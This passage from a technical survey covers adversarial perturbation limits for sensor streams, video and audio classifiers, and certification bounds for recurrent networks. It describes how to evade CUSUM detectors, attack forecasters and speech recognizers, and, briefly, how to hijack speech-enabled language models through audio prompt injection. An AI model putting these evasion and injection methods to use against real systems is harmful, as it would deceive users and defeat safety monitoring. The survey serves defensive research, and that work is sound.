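An attacker who knows these settings can still avoid detection by adding 2.5 degrees in the first frame and 0.5 degrees in each later frame. Over $N$ frames, the largest undetected error is $\tau + Nb$. After 100 frames this is 52 degrees, compared with 100 degrees for the test of single readings. CUSUM therefore slows this attack but doesn't stop it, and used alone it allows a larger first step than the single-reading test.

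For a fair comparison, both detectors must have the same false alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how to tune them to a chosen rate before calculating how much damage a hidden attacker can do. They expect past readings to help most against small, persistent attacks. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) uses CUSUM on power grids for the same reason, with a separate total for each measurement.

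A detector can also check the signs of the residuals. Ordinary noise makes some residuals positive and others negative, while the thermometer attack makes all of them positive. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* adds a test for such patterns, so an attacker can't keep pushing the readings in one direction and stay undetected.

Whether a change can be detected also depends on how many readings are altered. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) studies changes to a sequence of random values and derives thresholds, based on the size and sparsity of the changes, beyond which detection is impossible. Suppose a detector averages 400 independent readings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising all 400 readings by 0.2 shifts the average by four standard deviations, which is easy to detect, but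 raising only four of them by 0.2 shifts it by 0.04 standard deviations. The value of $\epsilon$ implied by a detector therefore depends on the frame limit.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) defines a hidden attack by an alarm threshold, a time horizon and an access budget. These resemble the three limits in the three-limit set, except that the alarm threshold replaces a fixed limit on the change to each value. The detector can also check that pedestrians do not appear or vanish between sensors. An attacker who adds five people to the count entering a street must therefore add five to the count leaving it to stay hidden, even if a change of five at one sensor would be too small to trigger an alarm.

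## Counting changes when a stream is read in overlapping windows

A system that monitors a patient or a machine must produce outputs before the recording ends. It usually reads a window of recent frames, gives an output, moves the window forward and reads again. If the window holds five frames and advances one frame at a time, the system reads each frame five times, first as the newest in the window and finally as the oldest.

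An attacker who tampers with the sensor changes a frame once, and that change appears in all five windows that contain the frame, whereas an attacker who intercepts each window on its way to the classifier can change the frame differently in each one. The same three limits therefore allow a much stronger attacker in the second case, so anyone defining a perturbation model for a stream has to state which case they mean.

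Suppose an alarm sounds when the newest reading in a five-frame window exceeds the oldest by some threshold, and each reading can be changed by at most 0.1. An attacker who intercepts the windows can raise the newest reading and lower the oldest in every window, adding 0.2 to the difference each time. If the attacker instead changes readings at the sensor, a raised reading increases the difference while it is the newest but reduces it four frames later, when it is the oldest. Alternately lowering four readings and raising the next four adds 0.2 to the difference in half of the windows but subtracts 0.2 in the other half. Over a long stream, no choice of changes at the sensor can shift the average difference more than negligibly.

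The frame limit has to change too, because a stream has no fixed length. One option is to allow at most $k$ altered frames in any window. A stream of 100 frames has 96 windows of five consecutive frames. With $k = 1$, the attacker at the sensor can alter every fifth frame, 20 in all, so that each window contains exactly one altered frame. The attacker who intercepts the windows can alter one frame in each of the 96, choosing the most damaging position in each.

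### One change per reading in forecasts

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* gives a formal definition of the attacker at the sensor. Let $v_t^d$ be the value of variable $d$ at time $t$. The attacker picks one change $p_t^d$ for it, and every window that contains time $t$ receives that change. The size limit is a share of the value itself:

$$|p_t^d| \le \epsilon\,|v_t^d|$$

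The main tests used $\epsilon = 0.1$, so no value could change by more than 10%, and a value of zero could not change at all. This may have prevented the attacker from changing average readings. Road occupancy is a fraction between 0 and 1, but the clean forecasts of it had a mean squared error of 0.57. An error that large suggests that the data were standardized, which turns an average reading into zero.

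The attack has to find changes that work across all the windows at once:

1. For each window, calculate how the forecast error responds to a small change in every reading.
2. For each reading, add up these gradients over all the windows that contain it.
3. Move the reading a small step in the direction of the total, using a running record of earlier steps to keep the direction steady.
4. Clip the change to 10% of the reading, and repeat the whole procedure ten times.

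If a reading appears in five windows and its gradients there are 2, −1, 3, −1 and 1, they add up to 4, so the attack raises the reading, although lowering it would do more damage in two of the windows. The printed formula for the third step multiplies by the reading instead of its absolute value, so it would move negative readings in the wrong direction. If the code did the same, the attack was weaker than it could have been.

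One experiment compared attacks with and without the requirement on TimesNet, a network that forecasts road traffic. The table shows how much each attack raised the squared error. ADJM and ATSG are earlier attacks designed for forecasts.

| Attack | Separate change in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| ADJM | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| ATSG | 103.7% | 3.2% |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 85.9% | 3.8% |
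| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Summed gradients | Not applicable | 15.5% |

The fall in the first four rows exaggerates the effect of the requirement. These attacks compute a separate change for each window, and the experiment made them consistent by picking one window's change at random for each reading. A change that works in one window may do nothing in the next. The best attacks in each column give a fairer comparison, 105.3% against 15.5%. This evidence covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that an evaluation that ignores the overlap could overstate the damage from a compromised sensor about sevenfold.

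Even under the requirement, the summed-gradient attack raised the error of four models by an average of 9.5% on the traffic data, 10.9% on data from an electrical transformer and 25.7% on electricity use. The largest increase for a single model was 55.6%.

### Clips that start at an unknown frame

Someone attacking a live video may not know where each window begins. Li, Song and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, using C3D, which reads clips of 16 frames. They ran a standard iterative attack on the same videos with the clip starting at each of 16 different frames, then compared the changes made to the same frame in different clips. When a frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the two changes had an average correlation of 0.39, and most other pairs of positions had lower correlations.

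A live attacker also has no time to compute a new perturbation for every clip. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce one 16-frame perturbation in advance, which the attacker repeats throughout the stream. It was meant to make the classifier mislabel one action, such as applying lipstick, and still label the others correctly. C3D mislabeled 84.49% of the lipstick clips when the perturbation and the clip started together, and 68.26% on average over all alignments.

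They then trained the perturbation to work after any shift, with frames that drop off one end returning at the other. The table gives the share of clips mislabeled, averaged over all alignments:

| Hidden action | Trained for one alignment | Trained for all alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | 68.26% | 84% |
| Sliding a hand right | 52.42% | 85.14% |
| Shaking a hand | 57.78% | 79.03% |

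Keeping an attacker from knowing where the clips start is therefore weak protection, at least for C3D, which is now an old classifier. Adding one fixed image to every frame avoids the alignment problem, and each frame gets a single change however much the windows overlap. This simpler attack worked on 84.64% of the clips of a hand sliding right but only 70.92% of the clips of a hand shaking. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to motion, which a fixed image disguises less well.

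### A certificate for average performance

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) proves a bound on how much an attacker can reduce a model's average performance over a stream. At each step, the model reads the last $w$ items and receives a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An item can be a single frame or a block of frames.

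Their first threat model lets the attacker alter each item once and limits the average size of the change over $t$ items:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} d(x_i, x_i') \le \epsilon$$

Here $x_i$ is the clean item, $x_i'$ the altered one and $d$ a distance, which is $L_2$ in the experiments. The second threat model lets the attacker alter the item afresh in every window, giving up to $w$ versions $x_i^1, \ldots, x_i^w$, and averages over all of them:

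$$\frac{1}{wt}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{w} d(x_i, x_i^j) \le \epsilon$$

The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value before the model reads it. In both threat models, the average score then falls by at most

$$w\,\psi(\epsilon), \qquad \psi(\epsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the Gauss error function. The proof for the first threat model goes as follows:

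1. Change the items in one window from clean to altered, one at a time. Noise makes the two versions of an item hard to tell apart, so a change of size $d$ alters the expected score by at most $\psi(d)$.
2. Add up these losses over the items in the window.
3. Each item appears in at most $w$ windows, so the average loss per step is at most $w$ times the average of $\psi(d)$ over all items.
4. The curve of $\psi$ flattens as $d$ grows, so the average of $\psi(d)$ cannot exceed $\psi$ of the average change, which is at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

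For $\sigma = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $\psi(\epsilon)$ is about 0.040. If the model is right 90% of the time on noisy but otherwise unaltered data and $w = 2$, its accuracy under attack is at least 82%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the window grows:

| Items per window, $w$ | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 19.9 points |
| 10 | 39.9 points |
| 25 | 99.7 points |

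The bound does not depend on the length of the stream. Kumar and colleagues contrast this with certificates for models that can use the whole history, which become useless on long streams.

Models with longer windows are not necessarily more vulnerable in practice. In the forecasting attacks with one change per reading, errors under attack fell as the input grew from 48 to 120 readings. Longer inputs may just have improved the clean forecasts, but the result still shows that the bound is a poor guide to which of two forecasters will do better under attack.

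Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on spoken digits and on six physical activities, mostly with windows of two items. For spoken digits, an item was 4,000 sound samples, or a quarter of a second. For activities, it was 250 frames from six motion channels, or five seconds. These large items keep $w$ small. An attacker might change an activity item by an $L_2$ length of 1, spread evenly over its frames. If each frame counted as its own item, the change per frame would be about 0.063, $w$ would be 500, and the bound would be 1.26, which guarantees nothing, although the system would also predict at every frame instead of every five seconds.

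The noise in the activity task was very strong, with a standard deviation of 4 to 10, compared with 1 for the readings. A network can be accurate on data this noisy only by combining many readings. The guaranteed accuracy starts from the network's accuracy on the noisy data, so stronger noise slows its decline but may lower its starting point. An average change of 1 is also small, since it moves each of an item's 1,500 values by only about 0.026 if spread evenly.

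The model processes one noisy copy of its input per prediction, while ordinary randomized smoothing may need about a million. This makes the method fast enough for live use, but individual outputs are random, and the certificate covers only their expected average.

In the tests, no attack pushed a protected model below its certified performance. Attacks that altered each window separately did much more damage than those that altered each item once, and brought performance closer to the certified level. The bound has the same form for both kinds of attack, so it gives no better guarantee to a defender who knows that the attacker can act only at the sensor.

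### Bursts within an average limit

An average limit lets the attacker concentrate the changes in a few items. With $\epsilon = 1$ and 1,000 items, the changes can total 1,000, so the attacker can move 25 consecutive items by 40 each and leave the rest unchanged. A shift of 40 is four times the noise in the example above, so the noise would hide very little of it.

The certificate still holds, because 25 consecutive items appear in only 26 windows of two. Even if the model's predictions for all 26 are wrong, accuracy over the stream falls by 2.6 points, within the 8 allowed. But 25 items of the activity data last about two minutes, which is long enough to hide a patient's fall. A limit of five altered items would rule out this burst, as would a cap on the size of each change.

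The three limits do imply an average limit. If an attacker may alter $k$ of $T$ frames, $m$ values in each and no value by more than $\epsilon$, the average $L_2$ change per frame is at most

$$\frac{k\,\epsilon\sqrt{m}}{T}$$

If an attacker can change two values by up to 0.1 each in three of 30 frames, the average Euclidean change per frame is at most about 0.014. A certificate for that average covers this attacker, but it also has to cover one who moves a single frame by 0.42. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) make the opposite criticism of $L_p$ limits on video, which assume an attacker who can add noise to every frame.

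### Attacking without seeing later frames

Some attacks need data recorded after the reading they change. The forecasting attack that sums gradients adjusts each reading using every window that contains it, and measures each forecast's error against the true values. With 96 readings per window and forecasts 96 steps long, it needs data from up to 191 steps after the reading, which is almost eight days for hourly data. The attack suits someone rewriting stored records, but a live attacker would have to predict the later data or do without it.

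Kumar and colleagues built an attack that does without it. At each step, it can alter only the newest item, because the earlier ones have already passed:

1. Calculate the unspent allowance, which at step $j$ is $j\epsilon$ minus the total change so far.
2. Try increasingly large changes to the newest item, up to that allowance, using PGD to find the most damaging change of each size.
3. Keep the first change that makes the current prediction wrong. If none does, leave the item clean and save the allowance.

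This attacker has less freedom than the formal limit allows. The limit applies to the average over the whole stream, so someone who knew that 1,000 items were coming could use the full 1,000 on the first, while the live attack can use only 1 at that step. The live attack is also greedy, since it causes an error whenever the limit allows, even if waiting would have produced a more harmful one. INTARG's rule of acting when forecasts are uncertain is one way to be more selective.

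An attacker with a frame limit who waits for a more vulnerable frame may never see one. Suppose the attacker may alter one of 100 frames and must decide on each as it arrives. If the frames come in random order of vulnerability, the best rule for catching the most vulnerable one is to let the first 37 pass, then alter the next frame that looks more vulnerable than all of those. This works only about 37% of the time. With the complete recording, the attacker could compare all the frames first, as Mu and colleagues did. Frames in a real stream do not come in random order, so a live attacker who has studied similar streams may do better than 37%.

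Kumar and colleagues also describe a 2022 attack on streams by Mladenovic and colleagues, in which the attacker knows only part of the target model and cannot revise earlier changes. The certificate from Kumar and colleagues covers such attackers because it holds even against one who knows everything about the model and can change past items again. It may therefore be very conservative for a live system.

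### Requirements on a sequence of outputs

An average score is the same whether 26 errors are scattered over an hour or occur in a row, but their spacing can determine whether anyone notices a fault. Many systems also combine several outputs before they act. Li and colleagues describe live video classifiers that smooth their scores over successive windows before naming an action, so one wrong window may have no effect.

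Engineers can write requirements on whole sequences in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. For example,

$$\Box\left(\text{fault starts} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,9]}\,\text{alarm}\right)$$

means that whenever a fault starts, an alarm must sound at that output or one of the next nine. The square stands for "always" and the diamond for "at some point in this interval". RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026* announces work by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Katoen on verifying STL requirements for classifiers that read sliding windows, under adversarial perturbations.

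Suppose each window holds five frames, the windows advance one frame at a time, and an alarm sounds after three "fault" labels in a row. A fault lasts for 20 windows, and the classifier labels all of them correctly on clean data. An attacker who alters one frame at the sensor can affect only the five windows that contain it. At worst, the third to seventh labels are wrong and the alarm sounds at the tenth output instead of the third. The requirement still holds, even if the classifier mislabels all five windows and none of them can be certified.

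To silence the alarm for the whole fault, this attacker would need to alter at least three frames, spaced so that no three correct labels come in a row. An attacker who intercepts the windows could silence it by altering one frame in each window, if that is enough to change each label.

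## Applying the limits to sound

A microphone records a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings called samples. Many speech recognizers cut the waveform into short overlapping slices and calculate the strength of each frequency in each slice. This gives a table with one row per slice and one column per frequency. The limits can apply to the waveform, where a frame is a stretch of the recording and a value is a sample, or to the table, where a frame is a row and a value is the strength of one frequency. The same three limits describe a different attacker when they apply to the waveform than when they apply to the table.

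### From waveform to frequencies

Suppose a recording has 16,000 samples a second, and each slice is 400 samples long and starts 160 samples after the previous one. Five seconds of sound contain 80,000 samples and 498 full slices. Away from the ends of the recording, every sample lies in two or three slices, so an attacker who alters one sample alters two or three rows of the frequency table. A half-second sound covers 8,000 samples and overlaps 52 or 53 slices, depending on where it starts.

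The limit on values per frame changes even more. A click that lasts one sample contains every frequency, so it can alter every value in the frames that include it. A steady whistle alters nearly every sample but only a few frequency values in each frame.

Some changes to the frequency table match no waveform at all. For example, take the samples 1, 2 and 3 and cut them into two overlapping slices. With two samples per slice, the frequency values are simply the sum and the difference:

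| | Samples | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Slice 2 | 2, 3 | 5 | −1 |

If an attacker raises the first sum to 4 and changes nothing else, slice 1 must contain 1.5 and 2.5. Slice 2 still contains 2 and 3, so the middle sample, which both slices share, would have to be 2.5 and 2 at once, which no loudspeaker can play. Fink and colleagues found a similar problem with normalized radiation readings.

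In the five-second recording, each slice has 201 frequency strengths, so the full table has 100,098 values calculated from 80,000 samples. Most tables of that size match no waveform, so an attack on the table can find failures that no sound could cause. Some recognizers merge neighbouring frequencies into a few dozen bands, which makes the table smaller and reduces the share of possible tables that match no waveform.

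*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) limits changes to the features that a network receives at each time step. Its classifier of Japanese vowels was 100% robust at every tested noise level when the noise affected only one step. If the steps come from overlapping slices of the audio, changing a single audio sample would affect several steps, so this result would not cover it.

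Letting the attacker choose any frames also allows too many combinations. A half-second sound can start at 72,001 different samples in the five-second recording, but there are about $10^{72}$ ways to choose 53 of 498 slices. It is more accurate to limit the duration of one continuous stretch of the waveform and then work out which slices it touches.

### Peak and loudness limits

The simplest size limit for sound is an $L_\infty$ cap on the waveform. Many recordings store each sample as a 16-bit number from −32,768 to 32,767. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, lists caps of 100 and 400 in earlier attacks and describes a change of 500 as "fairly perceptible".

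*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) attacks language models that accept speech, and caps the amplitude of the added sound at 0.02. It reports that the cap reduces the attack's success only a little, and claims that listeners effectively cannot detect the sound. However, on the usual scale from −1 to 1, 0.02 corresponds to about 655 in 16-bit units, which is above the level that *WaveGuard* calls perceptible. A short sound may be harder to notice than noise throughout a recording, but a listening test would be needed to confirm this.

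Decibels relate the perturbation to the speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compare the peak of the perturbation $\delta$ with the peak of the speech $x$:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

At −20 dB, the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Carlini and Wagner made ten altered versions of each of 100 recordings, so that DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer of the time, would transcribe each version as a different sentence of their choice. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the speech's peak.

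This measure depends only on the peaks, so limiting it amounts to an $L_\infty$ cap scaled to the loudest moment of the recording. The perturbation can be as strong in a pause as during speech, even though a pause has no speech to mask it.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average power of the signal and the noise, so a minimum signal-to-noise ratio limits the total noise energy over a recording, as an $L_2$ cap does. An attacker who puts all the noise into half a second of a five-second recording can make it ten times as powerful there as noise spread evenly over the recording, without changing the ratio.

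*TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on stopping attacks built for one speech recognizer from working on another, avoids this in its test recordings by spreading the noise evenly over time. It sets the ratio at 27 dB, so the noise has about 1/500 of the speech's energy. The altered speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility and 3.0 on a measure of sound quality whose maximum is 4.5. Even at this level, the noise may be faintly audible in pauses.

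### Limits based on hearing

*Dompteur* (2021) explains that people have a hearing threshold at each frequency even in silence, and that a loud tone raises the threshold at nearby frequencies. This effect, called masking, can make quieter sounds at those frequencies inaudible. A limit based on hearing therefore sets a separate maximum change for each frequency in each slice, and allows larger changes near loud speech than in a pause.

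Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate such a limit for slices of 2,048 samples that start every 512 samples. For frequency $k$, let $p_x(k)$ and $p_\delta(k)$ be the power of the speech and of the perturbation in decibels, and let $\theta_x(k)$ be the hearing threshold in the presence of the speech. The perturbation should satisfy

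$$96 - \max_k p_x(k) + p_\delta(k) \le \theta_x(k)$$

The first two terms shift the scale so that the strongest frequency in the speech is at 96 dB. Suppose that frequency measures −20 dB before the shift and the perturbation measures −70 dB at a nearby frequency. The left side is then 96 + 20 − 70 = 46 dB. People should not hear the change if the speech raises the threshold at the nearby frequency to 50 dB, but they probably will if the threshold is only 30 dB.

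Fixing the strongest frequency at 96 dB means assuming a particular playback volume. Someone who turns the volume up may hear changes that were below the threshold of hearing in silence. The limit is also soft, because the attack penalizes changes above the threshold but does not forbid them.

Qin and colleagues made Lingvo, an advanced speech recognizer in 2019, output their chosen sentence every time, and they report that the changes were effectively imperceptible in a listening study. In the tests in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners could hardly tell some altered recordings from the originals, even when they wore headphones and compared the two directly. The success rates are out of date because they come from much older recognizers, but the hearing thresholds still apply.

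*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) uses a more detailed limit. It accounts for masking just before and just after a loud sound, but applies an offset of −12 to −16 dB to keep the changes imperceptible. The paper contrasts this limit with the $L_\infty$ cap that allowed audible changes in an earlier attack on speech-enhancement networks.

### Half-second sounds

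The clearest example of a frame limit in audio is an attack that plays a short sound over someone's speech. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) limited the sound to half a second. They set no strict cap on its size in practice, but penalized its $L_2$ norm. They also penalized its distance from a recording of birdsong, so that it might pass for a phone notification. The attacker had full knowledge of both target networks. One identified which of ten people was speaking, and the other recognized ten one-word commands.

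Half a second is a large part of these recordings, which lasted 1.75 seconds for the speakers and one second for the commands. In a separate test, success rates passed 90% once the sound was longer than 0.2 seconds, which is still 11% of a speaker recording and 20% of a command. The half-second sounds had these success rates:

| Setting | Speaker recognition | Command recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed with speech digitally | 96.9% | 96.8% |
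| Office, first layout | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, second layout | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Apartment | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Parked car, engine off | 96% | 100% |
| Parked car, engine idling | 96% | 98% |
| Moving car | 74% | 78% |

The digital test covered about two million mixtures of speech and sound, with start times one millisecond apart. In the other tests, one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the sound at uncontrolled moments. Each figure for the car tests comes from only 50 attempts. When four people spoke commands live, the attack failed in 3 of 240 attempts.

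Li, Wu and colleagues trained each of these sounds, which they call universal, on recordings of a single speaker or a single command. The attacker had to know who would speak or which command they would give, but not when they would speak.

The sounds were also much louder, relative to the speech, than changes spread over a whole recording. In the office and apartment, they played at 50 to 55 dB, only 5 to 10 dB below the speech, which was about 60 dB. Carlini and Wagner's whole-recording changes averaged 31 dB below the speech. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from sound-level meter readings and the second from waveform peaks. It is also much easier to make a model choose one of ten labels than to make it produce any chosen sentence. Still, the difference is consistent with the video results, in which attackers who altered fewer frames needed larger changes.

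In a test of defences, rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 1,024 on the 16-bit scale lowered the success rate against the command recognizer only from 98.0% to 96.8%. In silence, such rounding would erase any change of 400 or less, so the sounds were probably well above the caps used in whole-recording attacks.

A frame limit seems to matter more for transcription than for classification. A classifier combines all its frames into one decision, so a strong change to a few of them can change that decision. An attack on transcription has to produce the intended words throughout. In trials on DeepSpeech, Li, Wu and colleagues found that the effect of a short sound usually faded after two or three words, and they used two sounds to change an eight-word command. Changing the whole recording avoids this fading, but it requires having the recording in advance, and Carlini and Wagner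 did not test their whole-recording attack over the air.

### Loudspeakers, rooms and timing

Echoes make a sound last longer. If a room's echoes take 0.4 seconds to fade, a half-second sound lasts about 0.9 seconds at the microphone and touches 92 or 93 frames instead of 52 or 53. A frame limit based on what the loudspeaker plays is therefore too low for what the recognizer receives.

Echoes can also raise the peak. Let $r$ be the room's impulse response, a list of the strengths of the direct sound and all its echoes. The microphone receives $\delta * r$, in which delayed copies of the perturbation add up, and its peak satisfies

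$$\|\delta * r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_1\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Echoes can make a perturbation larger at the microphone than at the loudspeaker. If the direct sound has strength 1 and two echoes have strengths 0.5 and 0.25, a perturbation capped at 0.02 at the loudspeaker can reach 0.035 at the microphone. Distance makes the perturbation weaker. In *AdvPulse*, moving the loudspeaker from 1 metre to 5 metres away lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 62%. At 5 metres, the sound was only about 2 dB louder than the background noise. A size limit should therefore state whether it applies at the loudspeaker or at the microphone.

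Attackers can try to make their changes work reliably in many rooms. When Qin and colleagues tested their changes in simulated rooms, a higher $L_\infty$ cap made the attack more reliable but also easier to hear.

A limit on the values per frame matters less for sound played in a room, because each sample from a single microphone is one number and the sound reaches every microphone nearby. In the frequency table, however, the loudspeaker limits the changes because it plays some frequencies poorly. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) found that taking human hearing into account pushed most of the changes towards high frequencies, especially when nobody was speaking. A cheap loudspeaker may weaken these high-frequency changes.

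An attacker who cannot predict when speech will start cannot choose which frames to change. The sound has to work at nearly any moment, much like the repeating perturbations for live video, so the three-limit set allows more than this attacker can do.

Timing also makes limits based on masking less reliable. A delay of 0.2 seconds can move a change from a loud vowel, which would mask it, into a pause, where people can hear it. The listener may also be closer to the attacker's loudspeaker than the microphone is. These problems may be why attacks on live speech use sounds like everyday noises instead of relying on the words to mask the changes.

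### Duration limits in newer speech systems

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 limit both the duration and the size of a sound and report how success depends on duration. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) is a clear example of one that does, with a short sound placed before the speech instead of over it. If the recording already has a pause there, the added sound changes only the frames in that pause. Otherwise, it makes the recording longer, and the table $\delta$ cannot describe the attack, just as it cannot describe deleted frames.

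One version of the attack inserts a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript. Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested several durations on two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and two of Whisper, both widely used families of recognizers, with a listed $L_\infty$ cap of 0.02:

| Duration | wav2vec 2.0 base | wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper base | Whisper large-v3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 94.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
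| 1 s | 94.2% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| 0.75 s | 92.4% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| 0.5 s | 7.6% | 89.6% | 45.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 s | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The cap for Whisper large-v3-turbo may really have been 0.03, because its result at 1.5 seconds is identical to one in the main tests, which used 0.03.

Shortening the sound from 1.5 seconds to 1 second made little difference, but success fell sharply for three of the four models between 0.75 and 0.5 seconds. The inserted phrase had 22 characters, including spaces. A recognizer that outputs at most one character per frame, at 50 frames a second, can output only about 12 characters in a quarter of a second. This limit may explain part of the drop. A simpler goal needs less time, as in a 2024 attack by Raina and colleagues, cited by Liu, Innuganti and Yan, in which a 0.64-second sound made Whisper output no text in more than 97% of cases.

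Another version replaces the entire transcript by making the recognizer stop early, so the speech that follows is never transcribed. With sounds of 1.75 to 3 seconds and a cap of 0.05, it succeeded 93.4% of the time on average across eight models. A frame limit offers little protection when the changed frames can make a system ignore the clean ones.

When played through the air, the two versions succeeded in 91.5% and 89.5% of attempts on average. However, in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop that recorded the speech, compared with 2.6 metres or more in *AdvPulse*. In the tests with people speaking live, the sound played as someone began to speak or during a natural pause, so its timing was not arbitrary.

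The size limit for these sounds is also looser than it looks, because it limits how much the attack sound can differ from an ordinary sound, such as a notification tone or a car horn, but not how loud the ordinary sound can be.

Twenty listeners rated how natural the sounds were on a scale from 1 to 5. Real environmental sounds averaged 4.1, and the attack sounds averaged between 2.4 and 2.9, depending on the target model. The sounds closest to their templates by signal-to-noise ratio (25.1 dB) had the lowest rating, and those furthest away (12.6 dB) had the highest. The ratings varied widely between listeners, but they don't support using this ratio to measure how natural a sound seems.

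*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) found that attacks on language models that accept audio succeeded more often when the attacker had a longer recording to alter. It also tested changes to a single 15-second segment in clips of one to ten minutes, a frame limit of 25% for the shortest clips and 2.5% for the longest. Although the altered segment was always the same length, computing the attack took 32 minutes for the shortest clips and 107 minutes for the longest, because the model had to process the whole clip at every step. In the video attacks, by contrast, altering fewer frames greatly reduced the computation.

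## Proving that no permitted change alters the output

Showing that no permitted change alters the output requires a proof, because an attack may fail only by missing a change that would. Most proofs for recurrent networks calculate a range that must contain every score the network could produce under those changes. Others rely on a classifier that takes a vote over many incomplete or noisy copies of the input, so that a few altered frames cannot change the majority.

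### Bounding a recurrent network

Lin and Hong set out the range calculation for a network that reads two frames, using the bounds from POPQORN. The network has hidden states $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ and a score $F_j$ for each label $j$:

$$h^{(1)} = \sigma(y^{(1)}), \qquad y^{(1)} = W_h h^{(0)} + W_x x^{(1)} + b$$
$$h^{(2)} = \sigma(y^{(2)}), \qquad y^{(2)} = W_h h^{(1)} + W_x x^{(2)} + b$$
$$F_j = v_j \cdot h^{(2)} + b_j$$

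Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, a curve or bent line that each hidden unit applies to its input $y$. Without it, the score would be a weighted sum of the readings and its worst case would be easy to find. The proof therefore replaces $\sigma$ with straight lines:

1. Calculate a range that contains each unit's input $y$ under every permitted change.
2. Draw two straight lines that enclose $\sigma$ over that range, one above it and one below.
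3. Start from the score. To bound it from above, replace each unit of $h^{(2)}$ with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The bound is now a weighted sum of $x^{(2)}$ and $h^{(1)}$.
4. Do the same for $h^{(1)}$, which leaves a weighted sum of the readings in both frames.
5. Add the most that the permitted changes can raise this sum.

If $w_{t,i}$ is the weight that step 4 gives to value $i$ of frame $t$, and every value may change by up to $\epsilon$, the final bound is

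$$F_j(X) \le F_j^U(X_0) + \epsilon \sum_t \sum_i |w_{t,i}|$$

where $F_j^U(X_0)$ is the weighted sum on the clean input, including its constant. The outer sum has one term per frame. With an $L_2$ limit on each frame, which Lin and Hong used in their experiments, each term is the $L_2$ length of that frame's weights instead. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound on the score. The proof succeeds if the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bound for every other label.

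To find the largest size it can certify, POPQORN repeats the calculation, raising $\epsilon$ after a success and lowering it after a failure.

LSTMs and GRUs are harder to bound because they multiply the outputs of different units. Ko and colleagues enclose each product between two planes instead of two lines, and use gradient descent to find good planes. Computing certificates for 1,000 inputs took about four hours on a server with 16 graphics processors when the LSTM read 4 frames, and a day when it read 14.

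### Why the bounds loosen over time

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the input's range lies on one side of zero, the function is a straight line there and the enclosure is exact. If the range crosses zero, there is a gap between the two lines that enclose the function. In an example by Lin and Hong, a unit's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09. Both lines have a slope of $0.09/0.13 \approx 0.69$, and the upper line is about 0.028 above the lower one.

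A recurrent network carries this error into every later frame. Ranges are wider in those frames, which usually makes the lines looser and adds more error. Suppose the enclosure adds an error of 0.01 at each frame and the recurrent weight multiplies the existing error by 1.2. The total error is about 0.05 after 4 frames and about 0.59 after 14. With a multiplier of 0.8, the total would never exceed 0.05.

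The certified $L_\infty$ sizes in Ko and colleagues' digit experiments also fell as the number of frames grew. A larger set of perturbations can't explain the decline. An image has the same number of pixels however many frames it is cut into, so a given $L_\infty$ limit allows the same changes.

### A bound for the three limits

The bound above lets every value in every frame change. It can be adapted to the three-limit set by changing only the last step. For each frame, let $A_t$ be the sum of the $m$ largest absolute weights $|w_{t,i}|$. Then, for every perturbation in $S(k, m, \epsilon)$,

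$$F_j(X) \le F_j^U(X_0) + \epsilon \times \left(\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } A_t\right)$$

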